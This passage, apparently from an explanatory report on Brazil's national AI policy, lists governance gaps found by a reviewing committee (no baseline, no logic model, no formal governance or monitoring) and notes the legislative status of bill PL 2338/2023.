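| No baseline, indicators or targets | There is still no consolidated baseline and no formal set of progress indicators. |
| No explicit logic linking actions to results | The PBIA has a preliminary chain from investment to activities and products, but the link to wider impacts is unclear. |
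| No formal governance structure | Several ministries and agencies share responsibility, but no formal document divides it among them. |
| No formal monitoring | Both documents refer to monitoring in general terms, without a timetable or clear duties for collecting and using data. |

The committee applied its own criteria, so the rows do not match exactly. It also describes the PBIA inconsistently, saying in one place that it turns the strategy into operational targets and in another that it lacks quantified ones. Still, the committee found progress mainly on the third point, and most of the gaps Sefti had described in 2021 remained. It also found no documented comparison of alternative policies, which Sefti had included in its assessment without reporting a finding. The committee judged that the state had too few AI specialists and no national programme to keep training them.

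In December 2024, the Senate passed PL 2338/2023, the bill the court's auditors had liked less. A year later, it was still pending in the Chamber of Deputies, according to Senado Federal. The auditors had assessed the 2023 text, so some of their criticisms may not apply to the version the Senate passed. The committee warned that without an AI law in force, the national policy depends on ministerial ordinances and administrative acts, which makes it less stable.
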